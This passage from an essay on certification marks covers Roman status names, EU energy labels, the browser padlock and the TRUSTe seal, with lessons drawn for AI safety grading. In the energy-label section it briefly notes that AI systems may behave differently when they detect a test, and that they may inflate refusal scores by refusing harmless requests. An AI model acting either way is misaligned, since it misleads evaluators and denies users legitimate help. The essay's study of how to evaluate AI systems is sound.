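*"Die Binnenwanderung" in Byzantine Egypt* (Keenan 2001) gives sixth-century examples of both Flavii and Aurelii. The Flavii include Theodorus, a clerk on the staff of the region's military governor, who owned land in at least three districts, and Phoibammon, the chief doctor of the city of Antinoopolis, who owned vineyards. The Aurelii include a villager called Psas and a dealer in purple called Pachumius, who moved to another town and kept a shop there for many years. Keenan argued that Egyptian society was more mobile than the empire's law codes suggest. A name that a man could acquire during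 his career suits such a society better than one fixed at birth.

Roman law also divided citizens by status into *honestiores* ("more honourable") and *humiliores* ("humbler"). The *honestiores* had legal privileges and suffered milder punishments. This division did not match the one between Flavii and Aurelii. Town councillors, for example, were legally *honestiores*, but many of them were not Flavii.

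The two divisions differed because they had different purposes. A councillor had standing in his town and owed it duties, many of them expensive. From Diocletian's time, a post under the emperor exempted its holder from such duties, and Salway regards the status nomen as a badge of that exemption. A rich councillor without an imperial post could therefore remain an Aurelius, while a soldier of modest means was a Flavius.

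Having neither name came to suggest that a man belonged to the clergy. Worp (2005), in *On the Aureliate of Clergy and Monks*, searched a database of papyri for churchmen called Aurelius. For the fourth century, Worp found eight deacons with the name and thirteen texts that mention deacons without it. Several dozen deacons lack it in the fifth century, and more than a hundred do in the sixth and seventh. After the early fifth century, only one deacon securely has the name, in a text from 548 or 549. Deacons apparently gave up the name, a mark of civil status, when they took church office, though monks often kept it.

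Worp found no convincing case of a clergyman called Flavius. Most apparent cases were modern editors' guesses at words missing from damaged papyri. In 541, for instance, a banker in Constantinople called Flavius Anastasius lent money to two men from an Egyptian village, one of them a priest called Victor. An editor had supplied "Flavius" in the gap before Victor's name, but later corrections removed it. Worp doubted such readings partly because the naming system leads one to expect no Flavii among the clergy, so his doubts cannot count as independent confirmation of that system.

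A missing name was informative only where a clerk would normally have written one, as in the body of a formal contract. Clerks often left out both Aurelius and Flavius in long registers such as tax lists, where repeating them for every person would have been tedious, so a reader could infer hardly anything from their absence there. Signatures could also differ from the body of a contract. In a lease of 585, the tenants are called Aurelii in the text but omit the name when they sign.

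### The families that declined Flavius

The old senatorial families of Rome held high office too, but the name Flavius was never compulsory and most of them did not use it. A name that came and went with an appointment broke with ancestral custom. It also reversed their belief that high birth obliged a man to serve the state, since a Flavius owed his rank to serving the emperor. The same families were slow to adopt the new titles of rank that the court introduced, such as *illustris*.

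Their inherited names still conveyed descent. Woudhuysen's *Myrmeicus or Myrmecius?* gives the example of Sextus Claudius Petronius Probus, consul in 371 and one of the most powerful men of the later fourth century. He is simply Probus in laws addressed to him, but Petronius Probus on a statue in Rome. That pair of names connected him with his father, Petronius Probinus, and his grandfather, Petronius Probianus, both consuls, an ancestry no emperor could have given an outsider.

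A name showed descent only if it was distinctive. Woudhuysen criticises the *Prosopography of the Later Roman Empire*, the standard modern register of eminent people, for suggesting that various men called Romanus were related or identical. One survey had found 585 people with that name. Even a rare name could mislead an outsider. Ammianus Marcellinus, who came from Antioch in Syria, mocked Roman aristocrats for their grand and obscure family names, but he mixed real names with others he probably made up, and few of his readers in the provinces could have told them apart.

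Egyptian clerks gave these aristocrats the name Flavius anyway. A senator with a long string of inherited names on his monuments in Rome may appear in a papyrus as Flavius followed by his last name alone. Salway attributes this to indifference or ignorance. The name was wrong, but the man did hold an imperial post, so anyone who took Flavius as a sign of rank would have been right.

### Whether Flavius was diluted in turn

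In the first volume of the *Prosopography*, which covers 260 to 395, Flavius is about 1.75 times as common as Aurelius. In the second, for 395 to 527, it makes up more than half of all recorded family names. In the third, which runs to 641, it is so common that the editors did not index it.

These figures resemble the spread of Aurelius after 212, but they describe a much smaller group. The register lists eminent people, most of whom owed their eminence to high office, which entitled them to the name Flavius. The name had become so common among them that it no longer distinguished one important official from another, but the register cannot show whether it had also spread to the general population. The first volume also begins more than sixty years before Constantine's victory over Licinius, so part of the rise between volumes reflects the years before Flavius was the established mark of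 rank.

Inscriptions cover a wider range of people than the register does. On the Christian inscriptions of Rome and Carthage, Aurelius accounts for about 23% of family names and outnumbers Flavius by roughly eleven to four, which puts Flavius at about 8%. The ratio of Flavius to Aurelius is nearly five times as high in the first volume of the register as on these inscriptions. The comparison is rough because the two collections differ in place and date, and some of the Flavii on the inscriptions may have inherited the name from ancestors who became citizens under the first-century Flavian emperors. But the gap is large and suggests that Flavius remained concentrated near the top of society.

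Salway connects the rise of Flavius in the register with the growth of imperial government, which took over more of the work of city councils. On this explanation, Flavii became more numerous because more people held qualifying posts, not because the requirement weakened.

The name Flavius did become a coarse measure of rank. Private soldiers, clerks and consuls all bore it, so it showed that a man served the emperor, but a reader needed his title to know how senior he was. The name conveyed almost nothing in a list of sixth-century ministers, though it still helped to distinguish the official from the villager in an Egyptian loan contract of the same period.

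Outside the empire, the name spread to people who held no such post. Authari took it for its dignity when he became king of the Lombards, in northern Italy, in 584. It was a false mark of imperial service in his case, but it can have misled few people.

### Why the name stayed reliable in Egypt

Even a few false holders can make a mark of something rare unreliable. Suppose five of every hundred men in an Egyptian town had a qualifying post and all five used the name Flavius. If five of the other 95 had also used it, a false-pass rate of about 5%, half the men called Flavius would have been impostors. Clerks could hardly have written Flavius and Aurelius into contracts in advance if many people had chosen the grander name for themselves.

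The link to a post is the most likely reason so few did, though this is an inference. A man's neighbours and the notary who drew up his contracts would have known whether he served in the local garrison or on the governor's staff. The town council also had a reason to care, because each man exempt from civic duties left more of them for the others. An Egyptian villager would have found it much harder to check whether someone was descended from a noble family in Rome.

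Egyptian officials still used the name Flavius more than sixty years after the Arab conquest ended the emperor's rule there. In 699 a Flavius Titus was governor of the regions of Arcadia and the Thebaid, and in 710 a Flavius Basilius administered the village of Jkow. Neither owed his post to a Roman emperor, but anyone who dealt with them could confirm that they held it.

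## The European Union energy label, whose top grades filled up

Flavius remained informative because few people qualified for it. The top grades of the European Union's energy label became much less useful because manufacturers improved their appliances until most qualified.

Since 1995 shops in the EU have had to show an energy grade on every new fridge, originally from A, the best, to G. Washing machines, televisions and other products followed. The grade measures efficiency rather than total consumption. For a fridge, the manufacturer compares its annual electricity use with that of a reference appliance of the same type and volume (Doganoglu, Grzybowski and Verboven, 2025, *How Effective are Energy Labels?*). A large fridge can therefore earn a better grade than a small one that uses less electricity.

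The label does not depend on an outside certifier. Suppliers are responsible for the accuracy of their own grades, and national authorities check them.

### A+, A++ and A+++

The thresholds for each grade stayed fixed while appliances improved. Klaus Rennings, an economist quoted in ZEW's *New Power Efficiency Label Released by the EU Is Little Informative*, put the share of appliances with an A at 90%, in a passing remark rather than a measurement. Raising the thresholds would have spread products across the grades again, but it would also have downgraded most of them.

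According to the energy-efficiency website bigEE, the EU could not agree to do this in 2003 and instead divided class A for fridges and freezers into A, A+ and A++. Washing machines had no official grade above A, so manufacturers invented their own, such as "A-10%" and "A-20%" (Michel, 2015). In 2010 the EU adopted A+, A++ and A+++ for labelled products generally. *Revising EU energy label* calls this a last-minute decision that consumer and environmental groups criticised and that did not satisfy the industry either. The EU had added a new tier above a full one, as the Romans did when they placed Flavius above Aurelius.

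The EU also sets minimum efficiency standards, known as ecodesign rules, which removed the least efficient products from sale. From 2014 every new fridge had to be rated at least A+. A shopper could easily mistake A+ for an excellent grade, when it was the lowest a shop could legally sell. The grade still accurately showed that a fridge met the A+ threshold, but it no longer meant that the fridge was more efficient than most others.

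The European Commission's *Impact assessment on Review of the Energy Labelling Directive* (2015) reported that most products were in the top classes. *The Effect of Energy Efficiency Relabeling on Purchase Decisions* (Böning, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024) tracked fridges and freezers at nine online retailers in Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. Of 1,059 models on sale in the months before the label changed in 2021, 18% were A+++, 53% A++ and the rest A+.

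### Whether shoppers responded to the plus signs

Shoppers could still use the label to tell an A+ fridge from an A+++ one, but they seem to have cared less about the difference between two plus grades than about the difference between A and B.

Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen, of the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland, tested this before the plus grades reached televisions. In their first experiment, German consumers made 2,148 choices between televisions that differed in price, brand, technology and energy grade. Half saw the A to G scale, and half saw a proposed alternative with grades such as A-20% and A-40%. The university's *New EU energy label critical for emissions' targets* (2009) reports that the energy grade had a weight of 34% in people's choices under the A to G scale and 24% under the alternative, while the weight of price was 35% and 44% respectively. People saw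 much less difference between A-40% and A-20% than between A and B, although the gaps in energy use were similar.

The EU dropped that proposal in favour of the plus grades, so Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) repeated the experiment with those in *Dynamic Adjustment of Eco‐labeling Schemes and Consumer Choice*. ZEW's *New European Union Energy Label Slows Down Sales of Energy-Saving Appliances* reports that consumers would pay €133 more for an A television than for a B, but only €49 more for an A+++ than for an A++. It also reports that the weight of the energy grade again fell by more than ten percentage points.

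The 2,244 choices in this second experiment came from only 187 people, and none of them bought anything. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021), in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences*, add that the plus grades were new at the time, so unfamiliarity may explain some of the weaker response.

### The return to A to G

*Regulation (EU) 2017/1369 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) abolished the plus grades in stages and set rules for keeping the scale useful by tightening the thresholds, which it calls "rescaling". Shops began replacing the labels on fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions on 1 March 2021 and had 14 working days to finish. The European Commission (2019) pointed out that an A+++ appliance could become a B without any change in the electricity it used.

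When the Commission introduces or rescales a label, it must set the thresholds so that it expects no product to qualify for A at the start and at least ten years to pass before most models do. If the technology is likely to improve faster, B must also start empty.

The regulation also requires the Commission to review a label for another rescaling if it expects the technology to improve further and estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B together. The Commission then has 36 months to complete its study and present the results. These thresholds are low enough that a review can begin while class A still distinguishes some products from others.

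Some washing machines were already in the top class of the new scale, which was meant to be empty. Schischke, Berwald and colleagues counted the new grades on a German price-comparison website in April and May 2021 for *Energy efficiency of consumer electronics and household appliances in the European Union*. Of 748 washing machine models, 18% were in class A and 24% in class B. None of the 819 dishwashers was in A and only 1% were in B, while most televisions were in G. The washing machine count leaves out discontinued models that still had the old label, so it may overstate the share in the top classes. Manufacturers had also known about the new scale since 2019 and may have designed machines to reach its top grade.

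These are shares of models, whereas the triggers refer to units sold. According to the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026), the EU's product database also contains around two million models but no sales figures, so officials usually need other data to establish whether a label has reached a trigger. The top classes for fridges filled slowly at first. Doganoglu and colleagues, whose sales data run to the end of 2022, found so few fridges in classes A and B that they left them out of their analysis.

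Rescaling is also slow. According to the Commission's report, the labels revised in 2019 took four to five years from the start of a review to publication, and later reviews have tended to take longer. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing new labels for five product groups, including ovens and air conditioners, that it should have rescaled by August 2023.

### What rescaling did to purchases

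Faure and colleagues tested the new scale on 1,099 people in Germany in 2018, before it reached the shops. Each participant chose between pairs of fridges. One group saw the old grades A+, A++ and A+++, another saw the same fridges graded G, E and B on the new scale, and a third saw both labels. People shown only the old label would pay €331 more for the best fridge than for the worst, while those shown only the new label would pay €564 more. Adding the new label to the old one made no difference, perhaps because people ignored information that seemed inconsistent.

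The effect on real sales was smaller. Böning and colleagues found that the share of online fridge and freezer purchases in classes F and G fell by about ten percentage points, with no statistically significant change in the higher classes. The results are preliminary, and the data do not record which label a shopper saw. The pandemic may also have changed who shopped online.

Doganoglu and colleagues used sales data from Belgium, France, Germany and Poland to model how shoppers choose a fridge. They simulated introducing the new label a month early, with the same products on sale. In the simulation, the average energy use of the fridges sold fell by 0.7% in France, 1.8% in Belgium, 1.9% in Poland and 2.2% in Germany. These figures exclude any effect on what manufacturers design, which may be the label's larger benefit.

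The effect was modest partly because rescaling moved most models from the top of the scale towards the bottom. In the data from Böning and colleagues, 80% of fridge and freezer models were in classes E and F after the change, and only 3% were in A, B or C. Many of the choices in the experiment by Faure and colleagues included a B fridge, which a real shopper would rarely have seen.

The information measure from the example of the thousand AI systems gives a rough estimate of the gain from rescaling. The old grades conveyed about 1.4 bits and the new ones about 1.8, out of a maximum of 2.8 if all seven grades were equally common. The measure treats all grades alike, so it does not capture that rescaling also makes shoppers less likely to mistake a poor fridge for a good one.

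Future rescalings may be less abrupt. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would let shops sell products with the old label for 12 months after the change. Faure and colleagues recommended keeping any overlap as short as possible, though their experiment put both labels on the same fridge, which is not quite what shoppers would face under the proposal. The next overlap could still be more confusing than the one in 2021, when plus signs showed which labels were old. When the Commission rescales washing machines again, an old A and a new C could stand side by side, and shoppers would have to notice a difference in the label's design.

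### Whether the grades matched use at home

The improvement behind the crowded grades was at least partly real. Faure and colleagues cite an estimate that the average energy consumption of new fridges and freezers sold in the EU fell by 12.4% between 2010 and 2014. But such figures are usually based on official tests, which did not always match energy use in people's homes.

In 2018 the EU's General Court annulled the label for vacuum cleaners, in a case brought by the manufacturer Dyson, because the official test measured cleaners with empty dust containers. A cleaner that lost suction as it filled could get the same grade as one that did not. Eight years later the Commission was still preparing a replacement label.

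Other tests also needed correcting. The European Commission (2021) explained that the old formula for televisions had concentrated on the screen, while the new one takes better account of the internal components. Schischke and colleagues note that the EU changed the test procedures for all the products they studied, to reflect real use better or keep up with new technology. Some appliances may therefore have lost grades in 2021 because of better measurement as well as stricter thresholds.

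Washing machine grades had a further problem because they depended on consumption relative to capacity. Topten (2015), which monitors the appliance market, found that machines in better classes were larger and that declared consumption differed little between classes. Portugal had both the highest share of efficient machines and the highest average declared consumption. A correct efficiency grade could therefore mislead a shopper who used it to estimate the electricity bill.

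Some suppliers also broke the rules. Schischke and colleagues cite a Commission estimate that non-compliance, partly due to weak enforcement, prevented around 10% of the potential energy savings. The 2017 regulation bans products that automatically change their performance during testing, and requires suppliers to get a customer's consent before installing a software update that would worsen the figures on the label. These clauses show that legislators took both risks seriously, but not how often either occurred.

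The energy label is therefore mainly a case of saturation, with some decoupling where the tests were unrealistic or suppliers ignored them. Rescaling addresses only the saturation. If a test measures the wrong thing, stricter thresholds do not correct the error and may reward manufacturers for designing products to suit the flawed test.

### What rescaling would require for AI safety

Rescaling needs a quantity that examiners can measure on a single scale, so that when they move a threshold, they know which products fall below it. It also needs an authority that can downgrade every holder at once. If only some manufacturers had been required to use the new scale in 2021, their appliances rated B would have looked worse than a competitor's still rated A+++.

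AI safety has no agreed unit comparable to the kilowatt-hour. An AI system may be good at refusing dangerous requests but poor at reporting its own mistakes, and experts have no accepted way to combine the two into one grade. Examiners can rescale the score on a single test, such as the share of harmful requests that a system refuses, but a system could raise that score by refusing harmless requests too. AI systems can also behave differently when they detect a test, a problem the EU addresses in appliances by banning those that detect tests.

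No authority assigns a common safety grade to AI systems. A private certifier can tighten its own standard, but the companies it downgrades can move to a more lenient competitor. Legislators could give a regulator the power to regrade every system, and the graded levels of AI assurance that some have proposed would eventually require someone to have that power. The regulator would have to work much faster than the Commission, since developers often replace a model within a year.

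A minimum standard may work better than a grade for some purposes. Doganoglu and colleagues also simulated a ban on fridges in classes F and G, with E-rated models taking their place. Average energy use fell by between 9.6% and 15.5%, several times as much as with the new label, although prices rose by 6.4% to 9.4%. A customer who only needs to know that an AI system is safe enough would gain more from the removal of unsafe systems than from a finer ranking of the safe ones. A minimum standard would still require a test that can distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones.

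## The browser padlock, which became universal and was withdrawn

Web browsers have long tested websites for one narrow property, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. For decades, browsers showed a small padlock next to the address of any site that passed. In 2023, when nearly every site passed, Google removed the padlock from the address bar of Chrome, the most widely used browser.

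The padlock meant that the page had arrived over HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol. A site that offers HTTPS needs a certificate, a file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. A certifier signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. When a browser connects, it checks the signature against a built-in list of trusted certifiers, checks the name and the expiry date, and makes the site prove that it has the matching secret key. The browser and the site then encrypt what they send each other.

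The visitor can therefore be confident that they have reached whoever controls that domain and that nobody in between can read or alter the traffic. But the certificate is not evidence that whoever controls the domain is honest. A criminal who registers a domain resembling a bank's controls that domain, and can get a certificate as valid as the bank's.

### Free certificates for everyone

Certificates used to cost money, and someone usually had to install and renew each one by hand. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certifier, began issuing them free and automatically in late 2015. A site's software requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a random code to place on the site or in the domain's public records. If the code appears there, the applicant has shown control of the domain and gets the certificate.

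Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016. By September 2018 it was issuing a million a day, and by late 2025 it often issued ten million a day. When the service opened, less than 40% of page loads used HTTPS, a level the web had taken 20 years to reach. Nineteen months later the share was nearly 58%, according to Let's Encrypt (2017). Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, puts the share at over 95% in many parts of the world, but does not attribute the whole increase to Let's Encrypt.

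### Phishing sites got the padlock too

Phishing sites imitate real ones to steal passwords or card numbers. The security firm PhishLabs counted how many of them had HTTPS, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, published the share. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2017* (2018) put it at almost a quarter of 54,631 sites, up from under 3% a year earlier. The share had levelled off at about 83% by the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2021* (2021) and was 82% in the *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2021* (2021), after which APWG stopped reporting it.

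More recently, in *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) scanned 33,387 phishing pages between April and August 2026, along with 34,115 ordinary ones. They obtained certificate data for 95.4% of the phishing pages and 98.6% of the ordinary ones. These figures are probably close to the shares that would have shown a padlock, but not exact, because a scan can fail and a browser can reject a certificate.

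The padlock had almost stopped being evidence that a site was honest. In mid-2016, when somewhere between 40% and 58% of page loads used HTTPS, an ordinary page was at least 13 times as likely as a phishing site to have a padlock. A year later it was a little over twice as likely. In the 2026 data the ratio is 1.03, so a visitor who gave a site a 50% chance of being honest should have raised that to only 51% on finding a certificate. The two earlier ratios are rough, because they compare page loads with sites and popular sites adopted HTTPS early, but that isn't enough to explain such a large fall.

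Certifiers had never tested whether sites were honest. The padlock was evidence of honesty only because certificates took money and effort, and a phisher whose site might last a few days had little reason to spend either. Free certificates removed that cost for everyone, and with it the difference in cost between honest sites and phishers that Spence's model requires. APWG describes a phisher who bought the domain onlinecheckdevice.live on 31 January 2018 and immediately used it to imitate PayPal, with a certificate from Let's Encrypt.

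Let's Encrypt was not the only cause. About 45% of the phishing pages in the 2026 data were on free hosting platforms, which commonly supply the certificate themselves. Other phishers broke into legitimate sites that already had one. But many phishers deliberately obtained certificates. In 2017 PhishLabs examined HTTPS phishing sites that imitated two heavily targeted brands and found that criminals had registered the domains of nearly three-quarters of them themselves.

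The padlock still accurately showed that a connection was encrypted after it became universal, but it no longer indicated that a site was honest, much as the name Aurelius stopped indicating a person's descent.

### What people took the padlock to mean

This would have done little harm if users had read the padlock as a mark of encryption alone. *It builds trust with the customers*, a 2022 paper by the Google researchers von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, reports a survey of 1,880 Chrome users in the United States. Only 11% thought the padlock meant a secure connection and nothing more. Another 59% expected a secure connection along with other protections, and 30% expected only other things, such as protection from phishing. Half of respondents thought it meant that entering data on the site was safe. Carroll's *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?* reports that only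 5% of UK adults understood the padlock.

People in the Google survey also saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop. With a padlock in the address bar, 74% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 50% without it. Among people who mentioned the padlock, 88% of those who misunderstood it found the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of those who understood it.

People may think harder about a padlock in a survey than they do while shopping. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues cite an earlier study in which every participant entered a password on a simulated banking site even though the padlock was missing. But they also cite an experiment in which more people clicked on phishing links or entered passwords when the phishing sites showed signs of HTTPS. The padlock probably influenced a minority of users and misled many of them.

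### The tier that checked the company

There was also a stricter tier, the extended validation (EV) certificate, which was meant to show who was behind a site. The certifier charged more and spent days or weeks confirming that the domain belonged to a registered company. Browsers displayed the company's legal name and country next to the address, so a visitor to PayPal would see "PayPal, Inc. [US]".

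Few phishers ever had an extended validation (EV) certificate. In the first quarter of 2021, PhishLabs found EV certificates on only 11 phishing sites, all of them hacked legitimate sites. An EV certificate was much better evidence than a padlock that a site was legitimate, but it failed because hardly anyone used it.

The best evidence of this comes from a Google experiment reported in *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019). For two weeks in January 2019, Google hid the company name from a random 1% of users of the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of installations. If people relied on the name, some of those who could not see it should have hesitated to submit a form or enter a card number.

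| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Company name shown | Company name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Page visits on which the user submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Offers to fill in saved card details that the user accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with the user closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Page visits on which the user opened the site information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

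Only the last difference is statistically significant. Users opened the panel by clicking on the name but seldom did anything there, and some clicks may have been accidental. Thompson and colleagues also looked at the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that one site had significantly fewer visits per user when the name was hidden.

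The sites in the experiment were genuine, so it reproduces only an attack in which the fake site is perfect except for the missing name. On a clumsier fake, the missing name might have prompted someone to look at the address. Users who hesitated in ways that Chrome does not record would have gone unnoticed. Google also makes the browser whose design was in question. Even so, the experiment was far larger than earlier laboratory studies, which had a few dozen participants each and reached similar conclusions.

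People overlooked a wrong name as readily as a missing one. Thompson and colleagues surveyed 1,242 people, showing them login pages for PayPal or HSBC, some with the wrong country after the company name. At most 8% of any group noticed, and the wrong country did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging in.

A user who did check the name could still be misled. One researcher obtained an EV certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another registered a second "Stripe, Inc." in a different state from the payments company and got a certificate for it. The certifiers made no mistake in either case, since both companies legally existed. Legitimate names could also be confusing, as when the personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

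These demonstrations make it unclear why so few phishing sites had EV certificates. Phishers may have found the checks hard to pass, or they may have decided that a mark victims ignored was not worth the fee. If users had started to rely on the company name, more criminals might have registered companies to get a certificate. We cannot tell from the PhishLabs counts how well the checks would then have kept criminals out.

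Apple removed the company name from Safari's address bar in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox moved it into a secondary panel in the autumn of 2019.

### From a mark of safety to a warning

Chrome's designers phased out the padlock. In mid-2018 the browser displayed the word "Secure" beside it. A few months later only the padlock remained. Slides by Thompson and colleagues show the planned last step, an address with no mark. The slides compare a car's "check engine" light, which drivers need, with an imaginary "engine OK" light, which they would soon stop looking at.

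Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral settings icon. In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, but by 2023 over 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used it. Google's researchers had redesigned the padlock in 2016, but most people still misunderstood it. Nearly all phishing sites displayed it, and the FBI was telling the public not to treat it as a sign of safety. The new icon appeared in September 2023, and the padlock moved one click away, where it described only the security of the connection.

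Chrome kept the "Not secure" label it had shown on sites without HTTPS since 2018. When nearly everyone has a mark, people learn more from its absence than from its presence, and a warning saves them from having to notice a missing icon. Thompson and colleagues recommend such warnings over marks of approval, partly because designers had already got people to heed full-page warnings more often.

Replacing the padlock with a settings icon made people less willing to buy from honest shops, at least at first. In the survey by von Zezschwitz and colleagues, 53% of people who saw the settings icon would have continued with their order, compared with 74% of those who saw the padlock. Only 6% of respondents mentioned the absence of a warning as a reason for trust. People who had learned to look for a padlock did not immediately learn to treat the absence of a warning as a good sign, though this effect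 may fade as they get used to the new icon.

A warning about missing encryption does little against phishing, because about 95% of phishing pages have certificates. Browsers deal with phishing separately, by checking addresses against lists of known dangerous sites.

### The protection outlived the mark

The padlock lost its value as a signal because almost everyone got the protection it stood for. According to Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025, 98.8% of requests from mobile pages travel over HTTPS, and 97.3% of home pages use it. Someone running a café's wireless network can no longer read most customers' passwords or insert advertisements into the pages they visit.

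Certifiers could have kept the padlock rare by investigating every applicant's honesty. Certificates would then have been expensive and slow to get, and millions of small sites would probably have stayed unencrypted. Let's Encrypt argued in 2015 that certifiers were badly placed to police websites anyway, since they see little of what a site publishes after it gets a certificate. Universal coverage is worth more than an informative badge when the protection is cheap and useful to everyone.

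This defence works only if the certificates are still correct. With certifiers issuing millions a day, four safeguards have largely kept them so.

Certifiers use an automated check that requires the same proof from every applicant, so the standard does not slip as the number of applicants grows. Since 2025 they have also had to repeat the check from several places on the internet, because an attacker who diverts traffic in one region could otherwise pass it.

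Expiry dates are another safeguard. A correct certificate can become misleading when a domain changes hands or someone steals the secret key, and browsers do not reliably detect when a certifier has cancelled a certificate. The CA/Browser Forum, where certifiers and browser makers agree on rules, is therefore shortening the maximum lifetime of certificates. It fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Some proposals for AI agents would similarly require periodic retesting.

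Frequent renewal does not inconvenience phishers. Çolhak and colleagues found that 93% of phishing pages outside the free hosting platforms had certificates valid for 91 days or less, compared with 61% of ordinary pages. Of the phishing domains whose age they could establish, 21% were at most a week old. Such a site has usually served its purpose long before its certificate expires.

Public logs guard against certifiers that issue certificates to the wrong people. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certifier, and created more than 500 false certificates. Attackers used one for Google's domains to spy on Gmail users in Iran. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but had not disclosed it. Google's engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that anyone can read. The logs' operators cannot secretly delete or alter an entry. Since 2018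 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack proof of submission to these logs.

The logs let a domain's owner find a false certificate, but do not prevent one from being issued. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest certifiers, had issued certificates for google.com that Google had never requested. But the logs help only if someone checks them. In September 2025 the internet company Cloudflare learned that Fina, a Croatian certifier, had issued 12 unauthorised certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 since early 2024. The certificates had been in the logs, and Cloudflare acknowledged that it should have noticed them.

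Finally, browser makers can expel a certifier by removing it from their lists of trusted certifiers. They did this to DigiNotar within days of the fraud becoming public, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. They expelled Symantec after a wider investigation in 2017 found that its partners had issued at least 30,000 certificates without proper supervision. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, citing repeated rule breaches and broken promises to improve rather than any attack on users.

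Browsers take longer to expel a certifier that many sites depend on. Chrome did not finish removing Symantec until October 2018, about a year and a half after Google first proposed it, because customers needed time to switch. But the threat of expulsion is credible even against a large firm, and it counteracts the incentive to be lenient towards paying customers, because a certificate that browsers reject is worthless to the site that bought it.

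Browser makers have this power because almost every visit to a website goes through their software. No company or agency has a comparable position between AI systems and their users, although cloud providers, app stores and large customers control some access.

It also helps that a computer can easily verify control of a domain. Few claims about AI safety are as easy to verify. One exception might be the claim that the model answering a customer is the same version the certifier tested, which a computer could in principle confirm by comparing digital fingerprints. A certificate for this match could spread to every AI system and remain true, but many customers would probably take it to mean that the system was safe.

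## Seals paid for by the companies they certify: TRUSTe and Delve

Browser makers can put a careless certifier of websites out of business, but most other certifiers face no such threat. Companies choose and pay the certifier that examines them, so a certifier that fails too many applicants may lose business to a competitor. TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, and SOC 2, a report on a company's data security, both work this way. Both had problems even though neither was universal.

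### A seal that was a bad sign

TRUSTe approved websites' privacy practices and let the sites display its seal, usually on the pages where visitors registered or paid. Microsoft and eBay both displayed it. TRUSTe had 28 member sites in January 1998 and almost 1,500 two years later. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, says reputable companies founded it because they preferred private certification to government privacy rules. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation.

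At first a site needed only a privacy policy to qualify for TRUSTe's seal, whatever the policy contained. Some later rules repeated existing obligations. US law already required senders of marketing emails to let people unsubscribe, for example, and the card networks already required sites to encrypt card numbers. Sites largely assessed themselves and paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year.

Edelman tested whether sites with the seal were better than sites without it. The sample was about half a million of the web's most popular sites, as measured by traffic data from a large American internet provider. TRUSTe published a list of its members, so the certified sites were easy to identify. To find out how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose automated systems visited sites much as a customer would. They entered a different email address in each form they found and counted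 the messages each address received. They downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. They also looked for scams, security attacks and links to other bad sites.

| Group of popular sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
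| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as common among TRUSTe's members as among other sites. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites but only 0.17% of trustworthy ones. A visitor who saw it should therefore have lowered their estimate of the chance that the site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6%. By contrast, even the lax test in the example of the thousand AI systems raised the reader's estimate a little.

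The difference was still statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. He made this comparison because TRUSTe's members might have run more complicated sites, which give an automated test more to flag. The difference also remained after he adjusted for a site's popularity and type.

TRUSTe replied on its blog that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It added that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe erred the other way. But that tendency would explain the result only if it affected SiteAdvisor's ratings of TRUSTe's members more than its ratings of other sites. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which the paper discloses.

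A more serious objection is that TRUSTe's rules and SiteAdvisor's tests covered different things. TRUSTe did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to bundle spyware with its downloads, so a site could satisfy every rule and still fail the tests. One member, Maxmoolah.com, promised free gifts, and a test address entered there received 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, so it may have been entitled to the seal. TRUSTe said that this site and another of the four Edelman had singled out were no longer in the programme, and that a third had been on its member list by mistake. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general, much as they misread the padlock, and for that purpose it was worse than useless.

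### Why the worst sites applied

A certifier that checks little cannot tell good applicants from bad ones, just as buyers in Akerlof's market for lemons cannot tell good used cars from bad. Economists call the result adverse selection, where the people most eager to accept an offer are the ones the other side least wants to attract, as when bad drivers buy more car insurance than good ones.

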